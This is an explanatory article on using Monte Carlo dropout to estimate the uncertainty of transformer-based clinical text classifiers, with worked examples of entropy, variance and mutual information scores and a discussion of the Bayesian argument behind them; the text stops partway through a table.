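# Monte Carlo dropout as an uncertainty estimate for clinical text classifiers, and how well it tracks diagnostic errors

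## What does a clinical text classifier do, and what counts as an error?

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of medical writing, such as a patient's account of symptoms or a hospital discharge note, to one or more categories from a fixed list. The categories can be diseases, billing codes or outcomes such as death. Many current classifiers are transformers, a kind of neural network that developers train on large amounts of general text before adapting it to a medical task. The network gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, which often differs from the actual chance that the answer is right, even though it looks like a probability. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) aims to give a better warning of possible errors. It runs the same network many times on one text, with random parts switched off, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. How well this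 uncertainty tracks wrong diagnoses depends partly on the network and partly on who decided what the right answer was.

### From a symptom description to a probability

Suppose a patient writes that her finger joints ache and that silvery scales flake off her elbows. Symptom2Disease is a public dataset of similar texts, with 50 descriptions for each of 24 diseases. In *CLIN-LLM*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 960 of these texts and held back the other 240. The text-handling part of their system has a typical design, built on a model named BioBERT. It would process the patient's description as follows.

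The software first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. BioBERT inherits its vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens from BERT, a general-purpose model from Google. This vocabulary is poorly suited to medical terms. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) show in *BioBERT* that it splits "immunoglobulin" into seven pieces. The software adds a special classification token to the start of the text, then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base version of the model.

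These vectors pass through 12 transformer layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes a weighted share of all the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. The vector for "scales" comes to reflect the nearby words "silvery" and "elbows", which bring it closer to the skin meaning than to the kitchen one. BERT and its descendants count as encoders because each token draws on the text to its left and right, whereas a generative model that writes text one token at a time can use only what came before. The classification token has no meaning of its own, and *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses its vector after the last layer as a summary of the whole text.

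A final classification layer turns that summary into a diagnosis. It holds one row of 768 weights for each disease, and multiplying the summary vector by these rows gives 24 scores, $z_1$ to $z_{24}$. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{24} e^{z_j}}$$

If the list had only three diseases, scores of 3 for psoriasis, 1 for chicken pox and 0 for dengue would give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier would output "psoriasis" with a softmax score of 0.84.

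The weights that produce these scores come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a text and trained the network to fill them in, using about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, with no need for labels. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights, adds the new classification layer and adjusts everything on labelled examples of the task. This takes little computation, and Hasan and colleagues needed roughly eleven minutes on a single graphics processor. A base-size BERT classifier for 24 diseases has about 110 million weights, but only the 18,432 in the classification layer start untrained, which is why a few hundred labelled texts can be enough to get a working model.

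The medical variants differ mainly in their pretraining data and in how much text they can process at once. Lee and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on biomedical research articles to make BioBERT. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, then continued pretraining on about two million hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database. They list as a limitation that all the notes come from the intensive care unit of one institution. Their models are usually called ClinicalBERT. GatorTron is another encoder for electronic health records. Longformer and its clinical version handle longer texts; Clinical-Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens, compared with BERT's 512. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, raised the limit to 8,192 and pretrained on clinical text from 20 datasets instead of one hospital. Another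 option is to split a long note into chunks and combine the chunk summaries with an extra transformer layer. A study covered by the review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* reached 2,560 tokens this way.

Researchers have largely moved to generative models. Sounack and colleagues point out that encoders are still used because they need little computing power and suit tasks where the output is a category rather than a paragraph.

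### Dropout during training

Dropout is a training technique for reducing overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorise quirks of its training examples. At each training step, it sets each number in a layer's output to zero with a fixed probability, using a new random pattern of zeros called the dropout mask. Devlin and colleagues used a probability of 0.1 in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so about a tenth of the values become zero at each step. Standard software scales up the remaining values to keep the expected total the same. A psoriasis prediction that depended on a single number responding to "silvery" would fail in about one step in ten, so training favours weights that spread the evidence across many numbers.

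Developers normally switch dropout off after training. Leaving it on would discard information the trained network can use and make its output for the same note vary slightly from run to run. Because of the rescaling, the full network behaves roughly like an average of the many thinned networks produced in training. MC dropout deliberately leaves dropout on, so its outputs are not repeatable. It also needs active dropout layers, and newer encoders have fewer of them. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), the ModernBERT paper, lists a dropout probability of 0.1 at the output of the attention step and zero in all other layers.

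### Three kinds of task

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov et al., 2025) is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods on clinical text, and its datasets cover the main tasks of clinical text classifiers. In the table, ICD stands for the International Classification of Diseases, the code system that hospitals use for billing and statistics.

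| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Records | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient Visits (a large European city) | One diagnosis out of 363 | 9,000,988 | ICD code in the visit record |
| MIMIC-IV | Any of the 50 most frequent codes | 115,250 | ICD-10 codes for the admission |
| MIMIC-III | Death, yes or no | 260,195 | Hospital record |
| Depression-Essays | Depression, yes or no | 557 | Clinical diagnosis |
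| Depression-Social Media | Depression, yes or no | 224 | Questionnaire |
| Three anxiety datasets | Anxiety, yes or no | 190 to 413 each | Questionnaires |

Softmax suits the psoriasis example, where the classifier chooses one diagnosis out of many, because it makes the probabilities sum to one. But a patient can have diabetes, heart failure and a urinary infection at the same time, so several billing codes can apply to one record. The MIMIC-IV records carry five of the 50 codes on average. In this multi-label setting, the network passes each score through its own sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and makes 50 separate yes/no decisions. If the classifier finds four codes out of five, one can count the whole note as an error or count one wrong decision among 50. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore test two policies, withholding entire notes and withholding individual codes. The notes also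 average 1,587 words, so plain BERT would process at most the first third.

For a yes/no outcome such as death, a classifier needs to output only one probability. Death is about as reliable as a label can be, but it isn't a diagnosis. If a model gives a patient a 30% risk of dying and the patient dies, the model has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Why 0.84 need not mean 84%

Fine-tuning adjusts the network to raise the probability of the labelled answer. Once the network classifies every training text correctly, it can still improve its training result by making all the scores larger. Doubling the scores in the psoriasis example from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 raises the softmax score from 0.84 to 0.98, although the diagnosis and the evidence are the same. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that modern models are often overconfident in this way. Inflated softmax scores would do limited harm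 if wrong answers still got lower scores than right ones, so researchers test the ranking of the scores separately from their values.

Another weakness of softmax is that it must divide all the probability among the diseases on the list. A patient with lupus, which is not one of the 24 diseases in Symptom2Disease, will still get a distribution over psoriasis, dengue and the rest, and it may assign a high probability to one of them.

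Uncertainty about a prediction can have two origins. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case or its label. One entry in Symptom2Disease mentions only tiredness, malaise and a lack of energy even after a good night's sleep, and its label is psoriasis. No number of similar texts would let a person or a model infer that diagnosis from those words. A skin examination might reveal it, but the classifier has only the text. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Suppose a classifier fine-tuned on adult admissions receives the note of a child with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Its training set held only two such cases. The note may be clear to a paediatrician, and a few hundred more examples would probably fix the problem. Either kind of uncertainty can lead to a wrong answer, so a score that measures only one will miss some errors.

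### When the label is not the diagnosis

A misclassification is a prediction that differs from the label in the dataset, while a diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong about the patient. Researchers count misclassifications because datasets provide labels to compare predictions with, but the two kinds of error differ whenever a label is wrong. If a doctor mistakes typhoid for dengue and records dengue, a classifier that predicts dengue is counted as correct, and an uncertainty method that rates the prediction as safe is also counted as correct. If the classifier confidently predicts typhoid, which is the right diagnosis, the prediction is counted as a confident misclassification, the most damaging result an uncertainty method can have.

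Scattered mistakes of this kind add noise to a test, but systematic ones are worse. If the doctors at a clinic regularly mistake one disease for another, the network learns the same mistake from the training labels, and there is no reason to expect its predictions for those cases to disagree across twenty runs with different dropout masks.

How accurately a label reflects a patient's condition depends on where the label came from. ICD codes record what someone entered for an admission or a visit, and Vazhentsev and colleagues call assigning them "inherently highly ambiguous". In cancer registries, registrars code pathology reports, so the label is based on examined tissue but is still one person's reading of a document. The questionnaire labels in the table record people's answers to a set of questions. In one of the anxiety datasets, the text to classify is the subject's description of a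 picture, and it's debatable whether a wrong prediction there is a diagnostic error at all.

Some datasets derive their labels from the text itself. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) used fixed rules to extract findings from radiology reports because diagnosis codes were not consistently available. A classifier that agrees with these labels has reproduced the rules' output, which may not match what was in the patient's chest. Rahman (2026) states in *Bengali Descriptive Symptoms-to-Disease Identification Dataset* that the texts simulate how a patient might talk and that the disease labels come from matching symptom keywords to known conditions. It is less clear whether Symptom2Disease describes real patients. Hasan and colleagues call its entries clinical cases and write that each includes vital signs such as temperature and heart rate, but *An Advanced NLP Framework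 for Automated Medical Diagnosis with DeBERTa* (2025) lists only two columns, the label and the text. If a text does not describe a real patient, a classifier's error on it is a mismatch with the label and not a diagnostic error.

Better labels exist. Sounack and colleagues tested their encoder on 2,270 MIMIC-III notes in which two expert annotators had each marked a set of conditions as present or absent. They measured how often the model agreed with the experts but did not examine its uncertainty.

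Ideally, a study would compare a text classifier's uncertainty scores with diagnoses that experts have re-examined or later events have confirmed, but none has come to light. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since such work could easily be in a specialist medical journal. Uncertainty research in healthcare has also leaned towards images. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) notes that earlier reviews mostly kept to medical imaging or to a single clinical task. The closest study found is *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), which includes 300 invented vignettes of three mouth conditions. Reviewers gave the vignettes average scores of 4.86 and 4.55 out of 5. They checked that the text fitted the label, which included confirming that the features supporting the label were present. The study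 also uses published reports of real cases, whose labels can be no more accurate than the reports themselves.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) gives some idea of how large the gap might be, although it tested a generative model rather than a fine-tuned classifier. The model answered questions about patients with a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist reviewed all 115 answers that differed from an expert consensus and judged 33 to be clinically significant errors. The other 82 fell into other categories, including answers where the model was right and the consensus was wrong or incomplete. These are one reviewer's judgements of the worst of ten runs, and experts had already adjudicated the consensus, so it had received far more scrutiny than routine billing codes do.

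## How does dropout at prediction time produce an uncertainty score?

An MC dropout score depends only on the fine-tuned model, the text and some random numbers. Calculating it doesn't require a label, so a clinic can compute it for a patient whose diagnosis is not yet known. Researchers use labels later to check whether the predictions with high scores were wrong.

Before 2015, researchers had averaged the outputs of many dropout runs to improve predictions. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) named the technique MC dropout and gave a Bayesian argument for treating the spread of the outputs as a measure of the model's uncertainty. In *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) applied it to transformers and found that it helped detect texts the model was likely to misclassify.

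### The procedure

1. Load the fine-tuned model in the mode that the software uses for ordinary predictions. The weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Switch the dropout layers back on, and nothing else.
3. Run the model on the same text $T$ times, with new random masks each time. Each run is a stochastic pass.
4. Store the $T$ lists of probabilities that come out of the softmax.
5. Average the lists, diagnosis by diagnosis.
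6. Compute a score from the average, from the stored lists or from both.

These steps require no new training. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this as an advantage over other ways of getting uncertainty from a neural network, which make training much more complex. Any classifier fine-tuned with dropout can be used in step 1 as it is.

BERT has two types of dropout layer, which *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) calls hidden dropout and attention dropout. Hidden dropout removes numbers from the tokens' vectors. At BERT's usual rate, it removes about 77 of the 768 numbers in the summary vector before it reaches the classification layer, and a different 77 or so in the next pass. Attention dropout removes some of the weights that mix the tokens' vectors. In the psoriasis example, one pass might drop the contribution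 of "silvery" to the vector for "scales" at one point in the network, and the next pass might keep it.

Step 2 includes the words "nothing else" to rule out a common shortcut, which is to turn dropout on by putting the whole model into training mode. Deep-learning libraries have a single switch for this. It usually does no harm in a plain transformer, but some classifiers add other layers that also behave differently in training mode. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales the numbers for each text using the other texts in the same batch, so one patient's score would depend on which other patients' notes were in the batch.

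The opposite mistake is to leave some dropout off. Some implementations build attention dropout into the attention step, where code that searches the model for dropout layers will not find it. If all dropout stays off, every pass over a note gives the same output, which looks like perfect agreement. Running one text twice and comparing the outputs will reveal this problem, but not whether only the attention dropout is missing.

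The passes are independent, so the software can put 20 copies of a note into one batch and give each copy its own masks. Gal and Ghahramani write that the running time is then the same as for a single run. This is true only if the processor can handle all the copies at once, and the total computation is still $T$ times as large. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) reports that 100 passes on a photograph of a retina took less than 200 milliseconds, even when run one after another. Vazhentsev and colleagues, who ran 20 passes on each clinical text, consider the extra computation a reason against using MC dropout in practice. Another version reduces the computation by running most of the network once, saving the result and repeating only the last part with dropout on.

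Storage is rarely a problem. For the outpatient dataset with 363 possible diagnoses, 20 passes produce 7,260 probabilities per visit. A program can discard the probabilities after each pass if it keeps running totals of each diagnosis's probability, the square of that probability, and the entropy of each pass, because all the scores below can be computed from these totals.

### Four scores from the same passes

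Let $p_{t,k}$ be the probability of diagnosis $k$ in pass $t$, on a list of $K$ diagnoses. Its average over the passes is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}$$

The *averaged confidence* is the largest of these averages. Subtracting it from one turns it into an uncertainty score, which papers call sampled maximum probability:

$$U_{\text{SMP}} = 1 - \max_k \bar p_k$$

This score is high whenever the leading diagnosis has a low average probability, whether every pass gave it 0.6 or some gave it 0.99 and others almost nothing. The score also does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other diagnoses, so averages of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) get the same value.

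The *entropy of the average* takes the whole list into account:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

The entropy of the averaged probabilities is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\log K$ when all $K$ diagnoses are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.10 for three diseases, 3.18 for the 24 in Symptom2Disease and 5.89 for 363 outpatient diagnoses. An entropy of 1 is therefore close to the maximum for the three-disease classifier but fairly low for the one with 363 diagnoses. Because this entropy uses only the averages, it cannot show how much the individual passes disagreed, and neither can the averaged confidence. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (2023) notes that entropy alone does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

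The *between-pass variance* measures how far the probabilities move from one pass to another:

$$U_{\text{PV}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{t,k}-\bar p_k\right)^2$$

If all the passes give the same probabilities, the variance is zero, even if those probabilities are split evenly between two diseases. Dividing by $K$ makes the values hard to compare between classifiers with different numbers of diagnoses. The same swings between two diagnoses produce a variance 121 times smaller with 363 possible diagnoses than with three. Within one classifier, $K$ is constant and does not affect the ranking.

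*Mutual information* subtracts the average entropy of the single passes from the entropy of the average:

$$U_{\text{BALD}} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the full list of probabilities from pass $t$. The score is zero if all the passes are identical, and high if each pass gives one diagnosis a high probability but the diagnosis differs between passes. One can read it as how much knowing the dropout mask would reduce uncertainty about the model's diagnosis. It is also called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Active learning means choosing which unlabelled texts to send to human annotators. BALD selects texts on which the passes disagree, because labelling a text that is ambiguous in every pass would do little to resolve the ambiguity. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* presents mutual information as a measure of epistemic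 uncertainty.

Variance and mutual information usually move together, but mutual information is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death, and half the passes give one patient a risk of 1% while the other half give 6%. For another patient, half the passes give 50% and half give 55%. The variance is the same for both patients because both gaps are five percentage points. The mutual information is about eight times higher for the first patient, whose risk differs sixfold between passes. This could matter for rare diagnoses, where most probabilities are small.

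### Two cases, two rankings

Suppose the classifier in the psoriasis example makes five passes on each of two patients' texts. Each pass gives probabilities for the short list of psoriasis, chicken pox and dengue, in that order. For case A, all five passes give (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). For case B, three passes give (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and two give (0.05, 0.93, 0.02).

The average for A is the same as each single pass. For B, the average probability of psoriasis is $(3 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.05)/5 = 0.59$, and the full average is (0.59, 0.39, 0.02). Psoriasis has the highest average probability in both cases, and that probability is higher for B.

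In B, three passes differ from the psoriasis average by 0.36 and two differ by 0.54. The squared differences add up to 0.972, and dividing by $T-1=4$ gives a variance of 0.243. Chicken pox has the same variance, since its probability rises by almost exactly as much as that of psoriasis falls, and dengue has none. The average variance over the three diseases is 0.162.

B's mutual information is the entropy of its average prediction, 0.757, minus the average entropy of its individual passes. The passes that favour psoriasis each have an entropy of 0.232 and the other two each have 0.296, for an average of 0.258. The mutual information is therefore 0.50, so about two thirds of the entropy in B comes from differences between passes. In A, every pass has the same entropy as the average prediction, 0.86, so the mutual information is zero.

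| Score | Case A | Case B | Less certain case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged confidence | 0.50 | 0.59 | A |
| Sampled maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.41 | A |
| Entropy of the average | 0.86 | 0.76 | A |
| Between-pass variance | 0 | 0.162 | B |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.50 | B |

If a clinic has time to check only one of the two patients, which one it checks depends on the formula. A paper that reports "the MC dropout confidence" without giving the formula omits essential information.

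Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, tested the averaged softmax output alongside another score, the entropy of the shares of passes in which each class comes first. Case A scores zero because psoriasis comes first in all five passes, and B scores 0.67. This score discards a lot of information, since a pass that gives psoriasis 0.50 and the next class 0.45 counts as much as one that gives psoriasis 0.95.

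The averaged confidence also has a variant that is easy to compute by accident. If a program averages the raw scores $z_k$ over the passes and then applies the softmax, case B comes out as (0.68, 0.27, 0.05) instead of (0.59, 0.39, 0.02). The confidence is nine points higher, although the model and the passes are the same.

These two cases are deliberately extreme, and the two measures often have less room to disagree in real cases. On retinal photographs, Leibig and colleagues found that the standard deviation between passes and the entropy of the average worked about equally well for choosing which images to refer. They also found that images with the same softmax score from an ordinary run could have quite different standard deviations. The extra passes therefore supplied information that the ordinary run lacked, but this difference alone does not show that the information helps to find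 errors.

Papers also differ in whether a high score means more or less uncertainty. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), a study of court cases, treats the scores as confidences, so a high value means a safe prediction. It describes its variance score as negative variance but prints the formula without a minus sign. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that smaller entropy indicates a more uncertain prediction, the reverse of what their formula gives.

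A reversed sign, or a similar error, may have made a good ranking look bad in one of the paper's results. The paper rates each score by how well it orders the cases, where 1 is the best possible order and 0 is a random one. When the model predicts death in MIMIC-III, the softmax score gets 0.38 and the entropy of the same ordinary run gets −0.27. With only two outcomes, both scores depend only on the larger probability, so they must put the patients in the same order and get the same rating. They do on all five depression and anxiety datasets. It is unclear what went wrong with the mortality figure, but it seems unwise to conclude from it that entropy is a poor score.

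### Which run supplies the diagnosis

Checking a classifier for errors requires a predicted diagnosis for each note, and MC dropout allows more than one way to choose it. The prediction can be the diagnosis with the highest average probability across the dropout runs, or the one from an ordinary run with dropout off. Gal and Ghahramani treat the ordinary run as an approximation to the average, and the two should agree for most notes. They are most likely to differ in close cases such as B, which an uncertainty score is supposed to flag.

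Suppose the ordinary run on B gives chicken pox 0.52 and psoriasis 0.46, and the dataset label is chicken pox. If the study takes its predictions from the ordinary run, this one is correct, and B's high mutual information of 0.50 counts as a false alarm. If the study uses the average instead, the model wrongly predicts psoriasis, and the same mutual information counts as a correct warning.

Averaged confidence can also be matched to the wrong disease when the prediction comes from the ordinary run. In case B, the ordinary run predicts chicken pox, but 0.59 is the average probability of psoriasis. Displaying "chicken pox, confidence 0.59" would therefore be wrong, because the average for chicken pox is 0.39.

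A third option is to output the diagnosis that has the highest probability in the most passes. This can also differ from the diagnosis with the highest average probability. If three passes give (0.52, 0.46, 0.02) and two give (0.05, 0.93, 0.02), psoriasis ranks first in more passes, but chicken pox has the higher average, 0.65.

Combining passes can also change how many errors there are to find. Holm and colleagues classified news articles into 20 topics and got a macro F1 of 0.82 with one stochastic pass and 0.86 with ten. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's predictions that are right with the share of its true members that the model finds, and macro F1 is the average over all classes. A stochastic pass is not the same as an ordinary run, so this doesn't prove that averaging beats ordinary predictions, but a good number of articles must have changed predicted topic.

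A study that tests the softmax score on the ordinary run's errors and MC dropout on the average's errors therefore compares them on different sets of mistakes. If MC dropout performs better, its ranking may be better, or its mistakes may be easier to rank. The cleanest solution is to fix one set of predictions and test every score on the same errors. Leibig and colleagues used the average of 100 passes, calling an eye diseased if its average probability exceeded 0.5, and took the standard deviation as the uncertainty. One of their example images had an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and was correctly called healthy. Another, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, was wrongly called diseased. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not state which run supplied their predictions, so small differences between MC dropout and softmax in their results should be read with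 some caution.

### One note, fifty codes

The MIMIC-IV task has 50 yes/no decisions, so it needs different uncertainty scores. The procedure is the same up to step 4, where each pass now yields 50 sigmoid probabilities.

For a single code $i$, Vazhentsev and colleagues define the uncertainty of an ordinary run as $1-\max(p_i, 1-p_i)$. A probability of 0.97 means a confident yes and 0.03 an equally confident no, and both get an uncertainty of 0.03. They give no MC dropout version, but replacing $p_i$ with its average over the passes is an obvious one:

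$$U_i = 1 - \max(\bar p_i,\; 1-\bar p_i)$$

The variance carries over directly, and the mutual information does as well if the entropy covers both answers, yes and no:

$$h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad I_i = h(\bar p_i) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(p_{t,i})$$

The entropy of a yes/no code includes a term for "no", $-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is easy to omit when reusing the softmax formula. The remaining term, $-p\log p$, is 0.15 for a code at 0.05 and 0.05 for a code at 0.95, although the two predictions are equally certain.

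The score $U_i$ is also based on the assumption that the model assigns a code whenever its probability exceeds one half. Developers sometimes choose a lower cut-off to avoid missing codes. With a cut-off of 0.2, a code at 0.21 is a borderline decision, but its $U_i$ of 0.21 makes it look much more certain than a code at 0.5, even though 0.5 is well above the cut-off.

To decide whether a person should review the whole note, someone has to combine 50 scores into one. Consider a note with average probabilities of 0.98 for hypertension, 0.95 for diabetes, 0.55 for heart failure, 0.04 for a urinary infection and 0.01 for each of the other 46 codes. Heart failure is the only doubtful decision. Four plausible rules give very different pictures of this note:

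| Rule for the whole note | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| One minus the highest probability of any code | 0.02 |
| Mean of the 50 per-code scores | 0.02 |
| Highest per-code score | 0.45 |
| Chance of at least one wrong code, if errors are independent | 0.69 |

The top row applies the single-diagnosis formula unchanged. It works badly here because one obvious case of hypertension makes the whole note look safe. The mean dilutes the uncertainty about heart failure because it includes dozens of codes that the model easily rejects. The highest per-code score reflects that uncertainty but doesn't distinguish a note with one uncertain code from a note with ten. The last rule does, but it assumes that coding errors are independent, which is unlikely because a model that misreads a passage about the heart may get several related codes wrong. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not describe how they combined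 the codes for their whole-note MC dropout scores, which makes the numbers hard to interpret.

Scoring each code separately avoids this choice. The model can assign 49 codes and leave heart failure to a human coder, who would otherwise have to redo the whole note. In an ordinary run, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that withholding individual codes raised accuracy far more than withholding whole notes.

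Accuracy is a generous measure for this task, however. On average, only five of the 50 codes apply to a note, so a model that always answers "no" would be right 90% of the time. The results were less favourable on F1, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers. Withholding 10% of individual decisions improved F1 much more than withholding whole notes did, but F1 fell sharply at higher rates. The paper's explanation is that the probabilities are not equally well calibrated for all codes, so a common threshold withholds too many correct assignments of some codes. Withholding 10% also means withholding five decisions per note, which is as many as the codes that apply. Above that rate, the model can easily withhold most of the diagnoses and leave mainly "no" answers.

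## Does disagreement between passes measure what the model does not know?

Papers often present between-pass variance and mutual information as measures of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to what the model has not learned. This is a strong claim because a dropout mask contains no information about which diseases were rare in the training data. The justification is Gal and Ghahramani's mathematical argument that training with dropout approximates a Bayesian calculation, which would measure this uncertainty. Fine-tuned transformers only partly meet the argument's conditions, and later work disputes how good the approximation is even when those conditions hold.

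### The Bayesian argument

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. A Bayesian treatment considers every possible set of weights $\omega$ and gives each set a probability. It starts from a *prior*, $p(\omega)$, which expresses beliefs about the weights before any training. Gal and Ghahramani use a bell curve centred on zero, so large weights start out improbable. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training texts $X$ and their labels $Y$ to give the *posterior*:

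$$p(\omega \mid X,Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(Y \mid X)}$$

Epistemic uncertainty should be high when the training set has few relevant cases and fall as more are added. If the training set has only two cases of Kawasaki disease, many sets of weights fit them about equally well, and the posterior spreads over all of these sets. Networks drawn from the posterior would disagree about a new Kawasaki note. A few hundred more cases would rule out most of those sets of weights, and the disagreement would shrink.

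Nobody can compute the posterior for BERT, because the denominator is an integral over all possible values of 110 million weights. *Variational inference* instead chooses a simpler family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. In Gal and Ghahramani's family, each layer $i$ has a matrix of fitted weights $M_i$, and a random mask sets each column to zero with probability $r$, the dropout rate. The distribution over the resulting weights is $q(\omega)$, and each stochastic pass uses one set of weights drawn from it.

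Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising the divergence between $q$ and the posterior is equivalent to minimising

$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The integral term is large when the masked networks give the training labels low probabilities. The KL term is large when $q$ is far from the prior, so minimising it discourages overfitting. The posterior no longer appears in the expression, so one can minimise the expression without knowing the posterior.

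Drawing one fresh mask per text at each training step gives an unbiased estimate of the integral, and ordinary dropout training already does this. Gal and Ghahramani approximate the KL term by a penalty on the squared weights. For a classifier with $N$ training texts, dividing everything by $N$ gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid x_n,\hat\omega_n) \;+\; \sum_i \frac{(1-r)\,l^2}{2N}\,\lVert M_i\rVert^2$$

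plus a similar penalty on the bias terms. Here $\hat\omega_n$ is the masked set of weights drawn for text $n$, $\lVert M_i\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $i$, and $1/l$ is the standard deviation of the prior. The sum over texts is the usual training loss. The penalty has the form of *weight decay*, which many developers use anyway to keep weights small. On this view, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted $q$, and the stochastic passes are samples from an approximate posterior.

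### Conditions for a pretrained transformer

The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Gal and Ghahramani explain in their appendix that layers without it get a single best estimate, so disagreement between passes cannot reflect uncertainty about their weights. BERT meets this condition only loosely. Its hidden dropout removes part of what each step adds to a token's vector, but the network then adds the result to the previous vector, so the numbers that reach the next weights are rarely zero. Attention dropout removes mixing weights, which the network computes for each text rather than learning them as parameters. The classification layer matches the theory best, because dropout zeroes its inputs directly.

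To save computation, Holm and colleagues repeated only the last part of the network, which leaves out uncertainty in the earlier parts. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, cites earlier work in which last-layer dropout clearly improved on the softmax score but recovered only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network. ModernBERT applies dropout only at the output of the attention step, which is also far from what the theory describes.

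The weight decay should equal $(1-r)\,l^2/2N$, where $r$ is the dropout rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $1/l$ is the prior's standard deviation, so it should fall as the training set grows. If a developer uses a decay of 0.01 and a dropout rate of 0.1 for both a set of 960 symptom descriptions and one of nine million outpatient visits, the prior's standard deviation would be 0.22 for the small set and 0.002 for the large one. One can always find a prior that fits the formula, but it's hard to see why a larger training set should justify stronger prior beliefs about the weights.

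Disagreement between passes also depends on the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall write in *Concrete Dropout* (2017) that well-calibrated uncertainty requires adapting the rate to the data, which researchers had done by trying several values. A fine-tuned BERT usually keeps the rate of 0.1 that Devlin and colleagues used. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the rate controls both how strongly dropout regularises training and the size of the estimated uncertainty, so a rate that gives good accuracy may give a poor uncertainty estimate.

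Pretraining causes a further problem. The theory describes the $q$ that best fits the labelled data, but fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and goes through the labelled texts only a few times, so it may stop well before reaching that $q$. A prior centred on zero also doesn't account for pretraining, where the model learned most of what it knows. *BayesDLL* (2023), a software library for Bayesian deep learning, has a version of dropout in which a dropped weight returns to the prior's mean. Standard MC dropout is the special case where that mean is zero. If the mean were instead the pretrained weights, each pass would mix fine-tuned weights with pretrained ones. That seems a more sensible way to represent uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning than setting weights to zero, which also removes some of its knowledge of English.

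### More patients, same disagreement

Even a network that met all these conditions might not become more certain as it saw more data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating a dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the examples plus a fixed penalty, and copying every example does not change that average. A Bayesian posterior would become narrower because it counts the copies as new evidence. They call the duplication result "somewhat contrived", but the problem also appears with new patients and with the weight decay that Gal and Ghahramani prescribe.

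Suppose a linear model predicts how many extra days patients will spend in hospital, using one weight for each disease. Each patient has one disease. For every disease, patients in the training data stayed two extra days on average, and individual stays vary around the mean with a standard deviation of one day. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centered on zero, also with a standard deviation of one day.

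This model is simple enough that we can compute its posterior exactly. For a disease with $n$ patients, the posterior mean is $2n/(n+1)$ and the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the prediction is the fitted weight $w$ in 90% of passes and zero in the rest. Training fits $w$ only to the steps that keep it, because its value has no effect when it is dropped. Minimising the objective above therefore gives $w = 2n/(n+1)$, which is the posterior mean, but the standard deviation between passes is $w\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3w$.

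| Patients with the disease | Fitted weight (days) | Exact Bayesian uncertainty | Spread between dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
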